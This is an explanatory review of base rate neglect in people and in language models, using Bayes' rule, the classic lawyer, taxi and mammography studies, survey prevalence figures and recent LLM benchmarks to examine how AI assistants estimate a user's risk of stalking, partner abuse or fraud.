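# Base rate neglect when language models judge rare personal dangers

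## Bayes' rule and how people misjudge rare events

Base rate neglect is the error of judging a case by its details while giving too little weight to how common such cases are. Psychologists began to measure it in people in the early 1970s, with short puzzles about taxis, lawyers and medical tests. It now matters for AI assistants too, because users ask them the same kind of question about their own safety. A woman writes that the same grey car has been behind her on three evenings this week and that a man at her gym seems to know which street she lives on, and she asks whether he is following her. Other users paste in a text message that may not be from their bank, or describe a partner who reads their phone.

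Her details are worrying, but they also have ordinary explanations. Neighbours drive home at the same hour, and people at gyms talk. A sound answer should account for both how much better the details fit a real danger than a coincidence and how often such dangers occur among people in her position. Do language models, the programs behind these assistants, consider both, or do they respond to the details alone? Mistakes in either direction can do harm, since a false alarm can send someone to the police over a harmless neighbour and false reassurance can leave someone to face a stalker alone.

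### One example, worked three ways

A base rate is how common a condition or event is in a defined group over a defined period, before anyone considers the details of a case. "One in a hundred" is a base rate only when the group and period are stated. In a single case, the base rate usually serves as the prior, which is the probability one gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account. The posterior is the probability afterwards. How far to move from prior to posterior depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. A detail that is equally common in dangerous and harmless cases has a ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability, even if it sounds sinister.

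Bayes' rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, joins these quantities. Take some invented figures (real ones for abuse, fraud and stalking are harder to pin down). Among people who worry that someone is following them, suppose that 1% are right. Suppose also that a certain sign, say the same car on three evenings, turns up in 80% of the real cases and in 10% of the harmless ones. With an upright bar for "given", the rule in its probability form is:

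P(danger | sign) = P(danger) × P(sign | danger) ÷ [P(danger) × P(sign | danger) + P(no danger) × P(sign | no danger)]

The numerator is 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008. The denominator adds 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099 to that, giving 0.107. Dividing the two gives a posterior of about 7.5%.

The odds form is shorter:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 10 = 8. The posterior odds are therefore 8 to 99, which is 8 chances in 107, or 7.5% again.

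We can also count people. Of 1,000 people who worry that someone is following them, 10 are right, and 8 of those 10 have seen the sign. The other 990 are safe, but 99 of them have seen it too. So 107 people have seen the sign, and 8 of them are in danger.

The sign raised the risk more than sevenfold, yet more than nine in ten of the people who saw it are safe. With a base rate of 1%, evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to bring the odds to even. If 10% of such worries were justified instead of 1%, the same sign would give a posterior of 47%.

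Several details together can overcome a low base rate, because their likelihood ratios multiply. A second sign as strong as the car would raise the odds to 64 to 99, a probability of 39%, and a third would raise the probability past 80%. This calculation holds only if the signs are connected solely through the danger itself, and often they aren't. For example, a woman who has begun to look out for grey cars will notice more of them, so a second sighting adds much less than the first.

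Suppose an adviser flags everyone who has seen the sign. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the adviser wrongly flags, here 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the danger is real, here 7.5%. People easily confuse the two. Of the 107 flagged cases, 99 are harmless, even though a method that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of harmless ones sounds accurate.

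An adviser is well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the people who are given a 7.5% chance of danger, about 7.5% turn out to be in danger. Calibration is useful but not enough. If ten of 1,000 people are in danger, an adviser who said "1%" to all 1,000 would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the ten.

### Lawyers, taxis and mammograms

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that the mix was 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One of the men was Jack, a careful, conservative 45-year-old who had no interest in politics and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

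This test can be scored without knowing how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering, because the likelihood ratio is the same for both groups and cancels out. The two groups' posterior odds should therefore differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4. If people given the 30% base rate for engineers say 50%, people given the 70% base rate should say about 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%, respectively.

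The participants understood the numbers. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, the two groups correctly answered 30% and 70%. Kahneman and Tversky also wrote a description of a man named Dick that was meant to be useless as evidence: he was thirty, married, able and well liked by his colleagues. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both groups, so the description led participants to neglect the base rate.

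They proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, a habit they called representativeness. Because Jack seems like an engineer, people conclude that he probably is one. They found the same thing when participants had to recall the base rate and apply it unprompted. Psychology graduate students read a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly and unsociable student with a taste for puns and science fiction, and ranked nine fields by how likely he was to be studying them. More than 95% put computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The rankings followed resemblance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97, even though the students did not trust the kind of personality test that had supposedly produced the sketch.

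An AI assistant's situation is closer to the Tom W. problem than to the Jack problem, because a user who describes a grey car does not say how common stalking is in the area.

Current versions of the task use much more lopsided groups. Beucler, Purcell and colleagues describe one with 996 lawyers and 4 engineers in *Using Large Language Models to Estimate Belief Strength in Reasoning*. Most people still pick "engineer" for Jack, but that is more likely to be right only if his description is more than 249 times as common among engineers as among lawyers.

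The taxi-cab problem involves no stereotypes. A cab is in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and a court finds that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. In *Evidential Impact of Base Rates*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) multiply the prior odds of Blue to Green, 15 to 85, by 80/20 to get 12 to 17, or a 41% chance that the cab was Blue. The cab was therefore probably Green, despite the testimony. The typical answer is 80%, which is the witness's accuracy. In one sample reported in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977), 36% of people based their answer on the witness's accuracy alone, and only about 10% came close to 41%.

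People ignore the 15% even though they can use it. When the story leaves out the witness, almost everyone answers 15%. Bar-Hillel argued that people ignore base rates because they think them irrelevant once they have more specific information. She cites an earlier study in which half the participants chose the argument that only the witness mattered, even though the correct argument was printed beside it. The answer also depends on what the base rate seems to describe. Tversky and Kahneman made the two companies equal in size and said instead that Green cabs caused 85% of the accidents. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the figure now made Green drivers seem reckless, and the median answer fell from 80% to 60%.

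Bar-Hillel also noted that this matters outside the laboratory. Because violence is rare, most of the people whom officials detain as dangerous may well be harmless, an argument several writers had already used against preventive detention. Similarly, if a company gives a lie-detector test to its whole staff and few of them have stolen anything, most of those who fail may well be innocent.

Doctors do no better. The mammography problem, which the researcher David Eddy made famous in 1982, gives a 1% base rate of breast cancer, a test that is positive in 80% of women with cancer and a false-positive rate of 9.6%. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) report in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* that 95 of Eddy's 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%. At Harvard Medical School, researchers asked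 60 students and doctors how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, if the test has a 5% false-positive rate. The answer is about 2% if the test misses nobody. According to Tversky and Kahneman, almost half answered 95%, and 11 of the 60 got it right.

### Counts instead of percentages

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage thought that psychologists were blaming people's reasoning for errors caused by how the puzzles presented the numbers. Percentages are a recent invention, and for most of history people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. A healer who remembered 8 sick patients with a symptom and 95 healthy ones with it could estimate the chance that someone with the symptom was sick as 8 ÷ (8 + 95), or about 8%. Such counts, which keep the proportions of the whole population, are called natural frequencies. They already include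 the base rate, so people don't have to account for it separately.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems, including the mammography and taxi-cab problems. They counted an answer as Bayesian only if both the number and the written working were right. With ordinary percentages, 16% of answers were Bayesian. With natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, 46% were, rising to 50% when the problem supplied only the two counts that the calculation requires. In a second experiment, rewording "the probability is 1%" as "1% of women" made no difference, as they had predicted, because the reader still has to do the same multiplication. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that 46% of physicians' answers were Bayesian when they saw counts, and that counts helped in all four diagnostic tasks.

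Later work has been less encouraging about the size of the effect, since most people still fail with natural frequencies. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a 2017 meta-analysis that puts the success rate at 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies.

The written working in the Salzburg study also revealed several distinct mistakes. Of 433 answers to problems in ordinary percentages, 69 were Bayesian. Another 67 just repeated the hit rate (the share of real cases that show the sign), 30 subtracted the false-positive rate from the hit rate, and 39 only multiplied the base rate by the hit rate. In the car example, these mistakes give 80%, 70% and 0.8%. Someone who answers 0.8% has used the base rate but still badly underestimates the danger. So a wrong answer to one of these problems does not by itself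 prove base rate neglect, and anyone who tests a language model with them has to check which wrong answer it gives.

### How general the error is

Nearly all the classic problems combine a very low base rate with a high hit rate and a low false-positive rate. In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) tested people on a wider range of these values and modelled each participant separately. Base-rate neglect extended beyond the classic problems, but participants split into one group that ignored the base rate almost entirely and another that used it almost fully. An average that suggests mild neglect may therefore describe hardly anybody. The narrow range of the older studies is less of a drawback for rare personal dangers, since these also have low base rates.

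Whether someone states the base rate also matters. In *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022) showed people red and blue chips from a bag and had them draw a bar chart of how probable they thought each possible mix of colours was. Some participants first supplied their own prior, while others received the average prior from an earlier group. Among those who supplied their own, 44% then disregarded it almost completely and 23% gave it nearly full weight, compared with 26% and 41% among those who received one. Ignoring a guess about an unfamiliar bag is more reasonable than ignoring a known crime rate. Still, the comparison suggests that people neglect unstated base rates more than stated ones, and conversations about personal danger almost never include a stated one.

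People also make the opposite error, in effect giving the base rate too much weight. In the 1960s, before the work on base rate neglect, the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, which is called conservatism. Someone who treated the grey car as three times more likely in a real case, when it is eight times more likely, would arrive at 3% instead of 7.5%. In a case with stronger evidence, the same habit would mean telling a person in real danger not to worry.

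Strictly speaking, conservatism means underweighting the evidence, so one person can be conservative and neglect the base rate at the same time. Howe and colleagues measured both tendencies in each participant and found no clear relation between them. In their first experiment, about half the participants were conservative and about half almost completely disregarded their own prior. Researchers often cannot separate the two tendencies from a single final estimate, because underweighting the evidence and starting from a low prior lead to the same cautious answer.

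### What a language model learns

Developers first train a language model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of human writing, then train it further towards replies that people or automatic graders rate highly. The model picks up human associations along the way. Beucler and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, how well various adjectives fit various professions, and its ratings matched average human opinion about as closely as the pooled ratings of four or five people did. But neither stage of training requires a model to estimate how probable a danger is. It computes probabilities for the next words, and "these are serious red flags" can be a very likely continuation of a frightening story even if the model has not estimated the danger.

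## What an accurate judgement of abuse, fraud or stalking requires

An assistant needs a base rate to estimate a danger. The 1% in the grey car example was only an illustration, but national surveys provide real figures. They record what has happened to thousands of people, including things those people never told the police, so they are a better guide than crime reports to how common a harm is.

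### How common these harms are

Agencies define partner abuse differently. *Violence against Women Prevalence Estimates 2023*, from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025), covers physical and sexual violence. *The National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey* (Zhang Kudon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that also include stalking by a partner. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) uses the broadest definition, which includes emotional and economic abuse and abuse by relatives. ONS (2024) defines stalking by anyone as two or more incidents that cause distress, fear or alarm, such as threatening messages or a person loitering outside the victim's home.

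According to UN News (2025), 11% of women aged 15 or older, or 316 million, experienced partner violence in the past year. WHO's count of women who have experienced it in their lifetime is 682 million, or about 24% of the same population.

| Harm | Group | Past year | Lifetime | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical or sexual violence by a partner | Women worldwide | 11% | about 24% | UN News, WHO |
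| Sexual violence, physical violence or stalking by a partner | US women | 5.2% | 34.0% | Zhang Kudon and colleagues |
| The same | US men | 2.3% | 17.0% | Zhang Kudon and colleagues |
| Domestic abuse | People aged 16 and over, England and Wales | 9.6% | 24.6% (since age 16) | ONS |
| Stalking by anyone | Women, England and Wales | 4.0% | 20.2% (since age 16) | ONS |
| The same | Men, England and Wales | 2.3% | 8.7% (since age 16) | ONS |

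Some harms are rare in any single year but common over a lifetime. In the CDC survey, 1.4% of women had experienced physical violence from a partner in the past year, but 22.5% had experienced it at some time in their lives. An adviser who confuses the two figures will be wrong by a factor of about sixteen. The past-year figure is better suited to a woman asking about the last few weeks, and the lifetime figure to one asking whether her fifteen-year marriage has been abusive.

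None of these numbers is exact. The CDC survey had a response rate of only 16.5%. The ONS figure for domestic abuse rose from 7.8% to 9.6% in one year. The statisticians think part of the rise is real, but that changes to the questionnaire probably affected its size.

Estimates of stalking in the United States depend even more on the choice of survey. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Stalking Victimization, 2019* reports that 1.3% of people aged 16 or older were stalked that year, down from 1.5% in 2016. But according to VAWnet's *National Intimate Partner and Sexual Violence Survey*, a CDC survey that began in September 2016 found past-year rates of 6.9% for women and 4.1% for men. That is about 5.5% of adults overall, nearly four times the Bureau's figure for 2016. The same CDC survey found that 31.2% of women had been stalked in their lifetimes. CDC's *About Stalking* puts the figure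 at about one in five after the CDC changed its methods.

The severity of the harm the user has in mind matters even more. Police in England and Wales recorded 338 domestic homicides in the three years to March 2025, or just over two a year per million people aged 16 and over. A user who asks "Am I in danger?" could therefore mean a harm that happens to one person in ten each year or one that happens to about one in 400,000.

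Fraud is also common. ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) estimates that there were 3.8 million victims in the year to March 2026, or roughly 8% of people aged 16 and over. Counting official complaints would give a much lower figure. ONS's latest bulletin estimates 4.5 million fraud incidents in the year to June 2026, but the national reporting service directly received only about 349,000 reports, or one for every 13 incidents. The US Federal Trade Commission's counts of fraud reports have the same weakness when used as base rates, because they include only the reports consumers choose to file.

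### Which base rate applies

A base rate describes a group, and everyone belongs to many groups. The group of similar cases an adviser takes the base rate from is called the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is called the reference class problem.

Suppose the woman who keeps seeing the grey car is 19 and lives in Leeds. The past-year stalking rate in England and Wales is 4.0% for women overall, but 10.5% for women aged 16 to 19. But she suspects a man she hardly knows, which points to a lower rate. In its 2016 survey, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics found that 21% of stalking victims named a former partner and 69% knew the offender in some capacity, so a rate for strangers alone would be less than a third of the overall rate.

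A narrower reference class fits a woman's situation better but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only her. An adviser must also avoid counting the same fact twice. If the adviser starts from the rate among women whose former partners have threatened them, the prior already includes the threat, so the threat shouldn't raise the probability again.

In the year to March 2026, 1.5% of people experienced domestic abuse by a current partner and 6.9% by an ex-partner. The 1.5% is too low a prior for someone asking about the person they live with, for two reasons. First, ONS classes a partner as current or former at the time of the interview, so the 6.9% includes people who were abused within a relationship and then left it. If they had asked an assistant for advice when the abuse happened, they would have been asking about a current partner. Second, the 1.5% is a share of all adults,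 including those who have no partner.

The reference class for a suspicious text message should be messages. The 8% figure is the share of people who fall victim to fraud in a year, not the share of unexpected bank messages that are fake. Someone who deletes nine fraudulent texts adds nothing to the number of victims. The base rate for messages could therefore be much higher than 8%, and it will differ between an unknown number and a saved contact.

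People who ask about a danger are not a random sample. Most people never wonder whether a car is following them, and those who do usually have some reason, so asking is itself evidence of danger. Suppose that 4% of women experience stalking in a year, and that 30% of those women and 3% of other women ask an assistant about it. Of 1,000 women, 12 of the 40 victims ask, along with about 29 of the other 960, so about 29% of the women who ask are victims. If anxiety leads 15% of the other women to ask, the share falls to about 8%. These rates of asking are invented, and crime surveys can't supply real ones because they count victims, not people who consult an assistant.

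The prior makes a large difference even when everyone agrees about the evidence. Take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, which is slightly stronger than the grey car:

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after the evidence | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 10 to 90 | 100 to 90 | 53% |
| 30% | 30 to 70 | 300 to 70 | 81% |

All three priors are defensible for a question about stalking. The first is close to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' rate for American adults, the second to the rate for the youngest women in England and Wales, and the third to the higher result of the two calculations about who asks. Moving from the first prior to the third has the same effect as adding evidence with a likelihood ratio of 42.

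The likelihood ratio for a worrying detail, like the base rate, has to come from people who ask. Nearly all of them have noticed something, including those who are safe, so such a detail separates real cases from harmless ones less well among them than in the general population. The car may be the reason the woman asked, so an adviser can't simply start from the rate among people who ask and multiply by 10 for the car.

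Some people in danger never ask whether they are in danger. Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026), in *Same violence, different answer*, point out that people usually begin to seek help once they have defined their situation as abuse, and that women under a partner's control often come to blame themselves instead. The request in their study comes from a woman who wants help apologising to her boyfriend for refusing to let him track her phone, and she does not ask whether he is abusive. A model that considered base rates only when a user named a danger would miss the possible abuse in her request.

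The reference class problem also complicates any test of language models. If a model gives the woman in Leeds a 50% chance of being right, a researcher can't mark that wrong without choosing a prior. The researcher can avoid this problem by stating the base rate in the prompt, but then the model doesn't have to choose one itself, as it does with real users.

### What to believe and what to do

A user who asks whether someone is following her also wants to know what to do about it. The right action depends on how likely she is to be in danger and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would cause.

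Let p be the probability that the danger is real. Let C be the cost of taking a precaution that turns out to be needless, and let B be the net benefit of taking it when the danger is real, after subtracting its cost. Taking the precaution gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + C) > C. The precaution is therefore worth its cost when p is above the action threshold:

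p* = C ÷ (C + B)

If B equals C, the threshold is 50%. If B is 50 times C, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. Telling a friend about the grey car and writing down its number plate takes a few minutes and could matter a great deal if the man is dangerous, so a threshold of 2% or lower seems reasonable. The woman's probability in the original example was 7.5%, well above that. She should take the precautions, even though more than nine in ten women in her position are safe.

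"This is stalking" is a claim about what is happening, and at 7.5% it is probably false. An assistant could correctly tell her that coincidence is more likely and still advise her to note the number plate. If it calls the man a stalker, it may give her a good reason to be careful, but it has probably also misinformed her about a neighbour. Such a reply could give sensible advice and still show base rate neglect in its diagnosis.

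The threshold depends on the precaution. Publicly accusing the man could seriously harm him if he is innocent, so C is much larger and the threshold is higher. If confronting a violent partner would make the violence worse, B is negative and there is no threshold, because the confrontation isn't worthwhile at any probability of danger. Warnings can also do harm beyond one conversation, because a user who gets one about every message may stop reading them.

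### False alarms in forecasts of partner violence

Better information would reduce false alarms, but perhaps not by much. Berk and Sorenson (2019), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events*, tried to forecast which perpetrators of partner violence would injure a victim in a later incident. They had much more information than an assistant usually has. Officers in one large American police department filled in a special form for every confirmed case of domestic violence in 2013. The forms provided 34 predictors, including earlier reports, threats, weapons, strangulation and whether the victim was crying or shaking.

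The data covered 22,449 perpetrators, about 5% of whom injured a victim in a later recorded incident that year. A conventional statistical model gave none of them a risk above 27%, so it would have forecast no injuries and been right about 95% of the time. High accuracy means little when the harm is rare, including for an assistant that tells everyone they are probably fine.

Berk and Sorenson then used a machine-learning method that treated a missed injury as ten times as costly as a false alarm, and tried it on 2,449 perpetrators it had not seen:

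| | Later injury | No later injury |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 67 | 763 |
| Not flagged | 77 | 1,542 |

Of the 830 people whom the method flagged, 67 went on to injure a victim, so 92% of the alarms were false. It also missed 77 of the 144 real cases, or 53%. (The paper gives the share missed as 47%, but by its own counts that is the share caught.)

The method flagged 47% of the real cases and 33% of the harmless ones, so a flag was weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.4. The risk was 8.1% among flagged perpetrators, compared with 5.9% overall. Berk and Sorenson add that false alarms were less common among the people with the highest scores, so a stricter cut-off would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more injuries.

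The value of the alarms depends on the action threshold. If catching a real case does ten times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or 9%, and the flagged group's overall risk was just below it. If a precaution's benefit in a real case is 50 times its burden, the threshold is 2%. Even the people the method cleared had a risk of 4.8%, so such a precaution would be worth recommending to every victim in the files, whatever the forecast.

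Forecasting a future injury is harder in one respect than recognising present abuse, because a user may already have evidence of the abuse, such as a threatening message. The police data also left out violence that victims never reported, and they reflected the effects of the police response. Officers in that jurisdiction must make an arrest when a victim has injuries, and an arrest may prevent the next assault, so the recorded risk is the risk after the police have acted. An assistant should be wary of applying it to someone who has told nobody.

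### Knowing the rate, thinking to use it and combining it

To judge possible abuse, fraud or stalking accurately, an assistant must have learned the relevant base rate, use it even when the user hasn't mentioned it, and combine it correctly with the evidence. Failure at any of these can produce the same overconfident reply, so researchers need a different test for each. They can test whether a model has learned the rate by asking for it directly, and whether it can combine the rate with evidence by supplying all the numbers, as in the taxi-cab problem. To test whether it uses the rate unprompted, they need to give it a story without numbers, as in the Tom W. problem.

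An accurate judgement requires knowing the percentage, the group, period and definition it refers to, and how quickly it goes out of date. UN News reports that partner violence worldwide has fallen by only 0.2% a year over two decades, so an old figure is still usable. Fraud incidents in England and Wales have risen by 34% since 2017, so a figure from that year would now be too low.

A model can have the knowledge and skill to solve a problem and still not apply them. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, found this when they asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code that predicts risk from past records. In one version, the code was meant to estimate a child's risk if the child welfare office took no action. The records included both families that had received help and families that had not. Because help can reduce the recorded harm, code that learns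 from all the records can underestimate a child's risk without help. One remedy is to use only cases where nobody intervened.

Without a hint, none of the six older models dealt with the problem in the child welfare and healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of their child welfare responses and 2% of their healthcare responses, but in 78% of their responses to an employment task. When the prompt stated the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of responses were right. For the newer models, a plain description of how past decisions affect outcomes was nearly always enough.

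In 57% of the newer models' child welfare responses without a hint, the written explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not solve it. An assistant might similarly mention that stalking by strangers is uncommon, then advise the user as if she were certainly being stalked. Writing code is very different from answering a frightened person, so the study shows only that a model can acknowledge a problem without acting on it. Researchers who find the base rate mentioned in a reply should therefore also check whether it changed the conclusion.

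Combining the base rate with the evidence requires a likelihood ratio, which compares how common the evidence is among victims with how common it is among other people. Official statistics usually provide only the first figure. According to the CDC, 78% of women who have experienced stalking say that the stalker followed, watched or spied on them. A survey that asks only victims about their experiences can't measure what share of women with no stalker believe that someone is following them. A model has to estimate that share from general knowledge, such as how often neighbours drive home at the same hour.

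A sign of partner abuse can itself be the harm. Zhang Kudon and colleagues report that 18.6% of American women have had a partner who monitored them by demanding to know where they were and what they were doing. The survey counts this as a form of coercive control. If a user describes such behaviour accurately, a low base rate is no reason to doubt that it happened, and the remaining question is partly whether it meets a definition of abuse. Base rates matter more when the user asks about something she can't observe, such as whether her partner will become violent.

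### What training text could do to a model's sense of frequency

A model's knowledge of the world comes largely from text, and people do not write about events in proportion to how often they happen. A woman who is being stalked may tell the police, a newspaper and an online forum, but one who learns that the suspicious car outside her home belongs to a new neighbour has little reason to write about it.

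Of the 107 women who saw the car on three evenings, 8 were in danger. If two of those 8 write about it online, and only one of the 99 who were safe does, then two-thirds of the written accounts end with a real stalker, although only 7.5% of the women were in danger. A model that learned the pattern in the accounts perfectly would greatly overestimate the risk to the women.

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) build a general theory on this idea in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*. The term "metacognitive myopia" comes from research on people who handle the information in front of them accurately but ignore where it came from. They argue that language models learn the patterns in a sample of text very well but lack adequate means to notice or correct for skew in the sample. The prompt narrows the sample further, because a model's reply follows the text that tends to accompany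 words like the user's. If a user describes a car that keeps reappearing, the reply may draw more on thrillers and crime reports than on accounts of ordinary traffic.

Base rate neglect is one of five kinds of error the theory covers. Scholten and colleagues class it among the three that other researchers have repeatedly documented in models, and describe the other two as predictions that still need testing. This evidence does not show that skewed text causes the neglect, because a model could make the same mistake by failing to apply a rate it had learned correctly. The paper offers a framework and does not compare models' estimates of how common stalking or abuse is with survey figures, so it does not establish how large any distortion might be.

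It is also uncertain whether models overestimate or underestimate these dangers. Fewer than a third of American stalking victims told the police in 2019, and little is written about harms that people keep to themselves. Chang and colleagues describe how controlling partners present surveillance as love or worry, and a model trained on many such accounts could learn to accept that explanation. Training text also includes the official bulletins, so a model may be able to quote the correct rate for stalking while still judging a particular story by the other stories in its training text. To find out, a researcher would have to ask the same model for the rate and for judgements of individual cases, then check whether the two agree.

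## Tests of Bayesian reasoning in language models

Researchers first tested language models on Bayes' rule with puzzles that psychologists had used on people. Most of these tests state the base rate in the prompt, which makes the answers easy to grade. They measure whether a model can combine a base rate with evidence, but not whether it can recall the rate or will use it unprompted. Far fewer tests require a model to recall the rate. Newer models combine base rates with evidence well, especially when they write out their reasoning first.

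### The first chatbot tests

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave chatbots the mammography problem in March 2023 and again that August. ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-3.5, solved it with Bayes' rule in March but got it wrong in August. Google's Bard merely repeated the base rate in March but answered correctly in August. GPT-4, tested only in August, was also correct. Talboy and Fuller began each session by telling the chatbot to imagine being a human without reference materials, which may have encouraged humanlike mistakes.

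Talboy and Fuller then removed the numbers from the problem but still asked for a numerical answer. Both OpenAI models answered 10%, which the paper gives as the base rate, and Bard answered 80%, the test's hit rate. Repeating the hit rate was also one of the most common mistakes among the students in Salzburg. Talboy and Fuller count 7.7% as correct, but a base rate of 10% would give 48% with the other figures from the classic problem.

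By the end of 2024, the leading models could usually solve problems that stated both the base rate and the likelihoods. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested fifteen models on such problems, and the strongest ones outperformed people. Li and Rui then kept the base rate but removed the likelihoods, in a version of the lawyers-and-engineers task. They told the models that psychologists had written descriptions of 100 successful professors, 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities, or the reverse. They then gave the models one description, of a man named Jason, and asked for the probability that he was a computer scientist.

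As in the original task, the strength of the description cancels out, and here the posterior odds under the two base rates should differ by a factor of 9. When the description pointed to neither field, four of the six models passed this test by answering with the base rate, about 75% or 25%. People do worse with such descriptions, averaging 63% and 43% in comparable studies.

The result changed when a vivid description made Jason sound like a computer scientist. GPT-4 then gave 82% with the high base rate and 79% with the low one. If 79% were right for the low base rate, the answer for the high one should have been 97%. Across the six models, the odds differed by a factor of between 1.2 and 2.6, when Bayes' rule requires a factor of 9. The models had used the base rate when the description was bland, but the vivid description almost cancelled its effect. Replacing "indicate" with "compute"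 in the question was enough to make them work through Bayes' rule.

### Balls in cages

People can disagree about how strong the evidence is in a description like Jason's. *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a design that economists had used on students in the 1990s. In bingo cage A, two-thirds of the balls carry the letter N, and in cage B, half do. A roll of a ten-sided die selects the cage, with a 30%, 40%, 60% or 70% chance that it is A. Someone draws six balls from the selected cage, putting each one back before drawing the next. The subject sees the results and says which cage the balls more likely came from.

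Suppose cage A had a 30% prior chance and four of the six balls show an N. The likelihood ratio is (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)² ÷ (1/2)⁶, or about 1.4 in favour of A. The prior odds are 3 to 7, so the posterior odds are 0.6 to 1, which is a 38% chance of A. Someone who looks only at the balls will therefore choose A, even though B is more likely.

The models explained their answers, so Mu and colleagues could see where each one went wrong. They had a newer model, o3-mini, mark 500 responses from each of three OpenAI models, and checked 50 per model by hand.

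| Share of responses | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the prior | 82.4% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Miscalculated the likelihood | 70.0% | 67.8% | 13.6% |
| Did not reach a correct posterior | 98.4% | 72.0% | 21.8% |
| Chose the less likely cage | 35.2% | 14.2% | 9.2% |

More than 80% of GPT-3.5's decisions used only the likelihood, a clear case of base rate neglect because the prompt included the prior. GPT-4 almost always tried to use the prior but usually got the arithmetic wrong. It reached a correct posterior 28% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. Final answers alone would not have shown whether a model ignored the prior or miscalculated with it. They also would not have revealed one of GPT-4o's odder mistakes, in which it correctly calculated the posterior for cage A as 2,612,736/4,200,459, or 62%, and then chose cage B.

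Mu and colleagues also compared each subject's chance of picking the right cage with the best possible chance. GPT-3.5 achieved 84.9% of the best possible chance, GPT-4 96.0%, GPT-4o 97.5% and the students 96.5%. In a smaller test, OpenAI's o1 came close to 100%. Retelling the problem with ponds and fish did not significantly change the results of the three GPT models, so the improvement did not depend on familiar wording about balls.

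GPT-3.5 ignored the prior in most of its answers but chose the wrong cage in only about a third. Ignoring a prior between 30% and 70% often still leads to the right cage. The error matters more when a danger is rare. In the grey car example, a model that ignored the 1% base rate and treated danger and coincidence as equally likely at the start would turn a likelihood ratio of 8 into an 89% chance of danger, when the correct figure is 7.5%.

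### Base rates in the 2026 bias batteries

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) comes closer to rare dangers, using base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%. It has 24 new scenarios, each with a test whose hit rate and false-positive rate are given in the prompt. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the correct answers for the three base rates are 8%, 50% and 79%. A model that neglected the base rate would give similar answers for all three. The study includes recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

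In preliminary screening, models solved these problems too reliably for the test to separate good performance from better. In later experiments, their answers came close to the exact posterior when the prompt asked for the calculation in short steps. Asking for several estimates with weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points compared with asking for the estimates alone. Jhang concludes that a model with near-perfect arithmetic can still be biased by context.

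Jhang also tested the conjunction fallacy, which is the error of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. It is easy to confuse with base rate neglect, but a model can avoid it without knowing or using any base rate. In one item, Tomasz, 34, spends his weekends hiking with a camera and notes down every bird he sees. He cannot be more likely to be a lorry driver who belongs to a birdwatching club than to be a lorry driver, whether lorry drivers are common or rare.

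Models have also become less prone to that error. Jhang reports that Imannezhad and colleagues found it in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements and 58.5% of people's. But these figures don't measure how GPT-5 treats a 1% prior.

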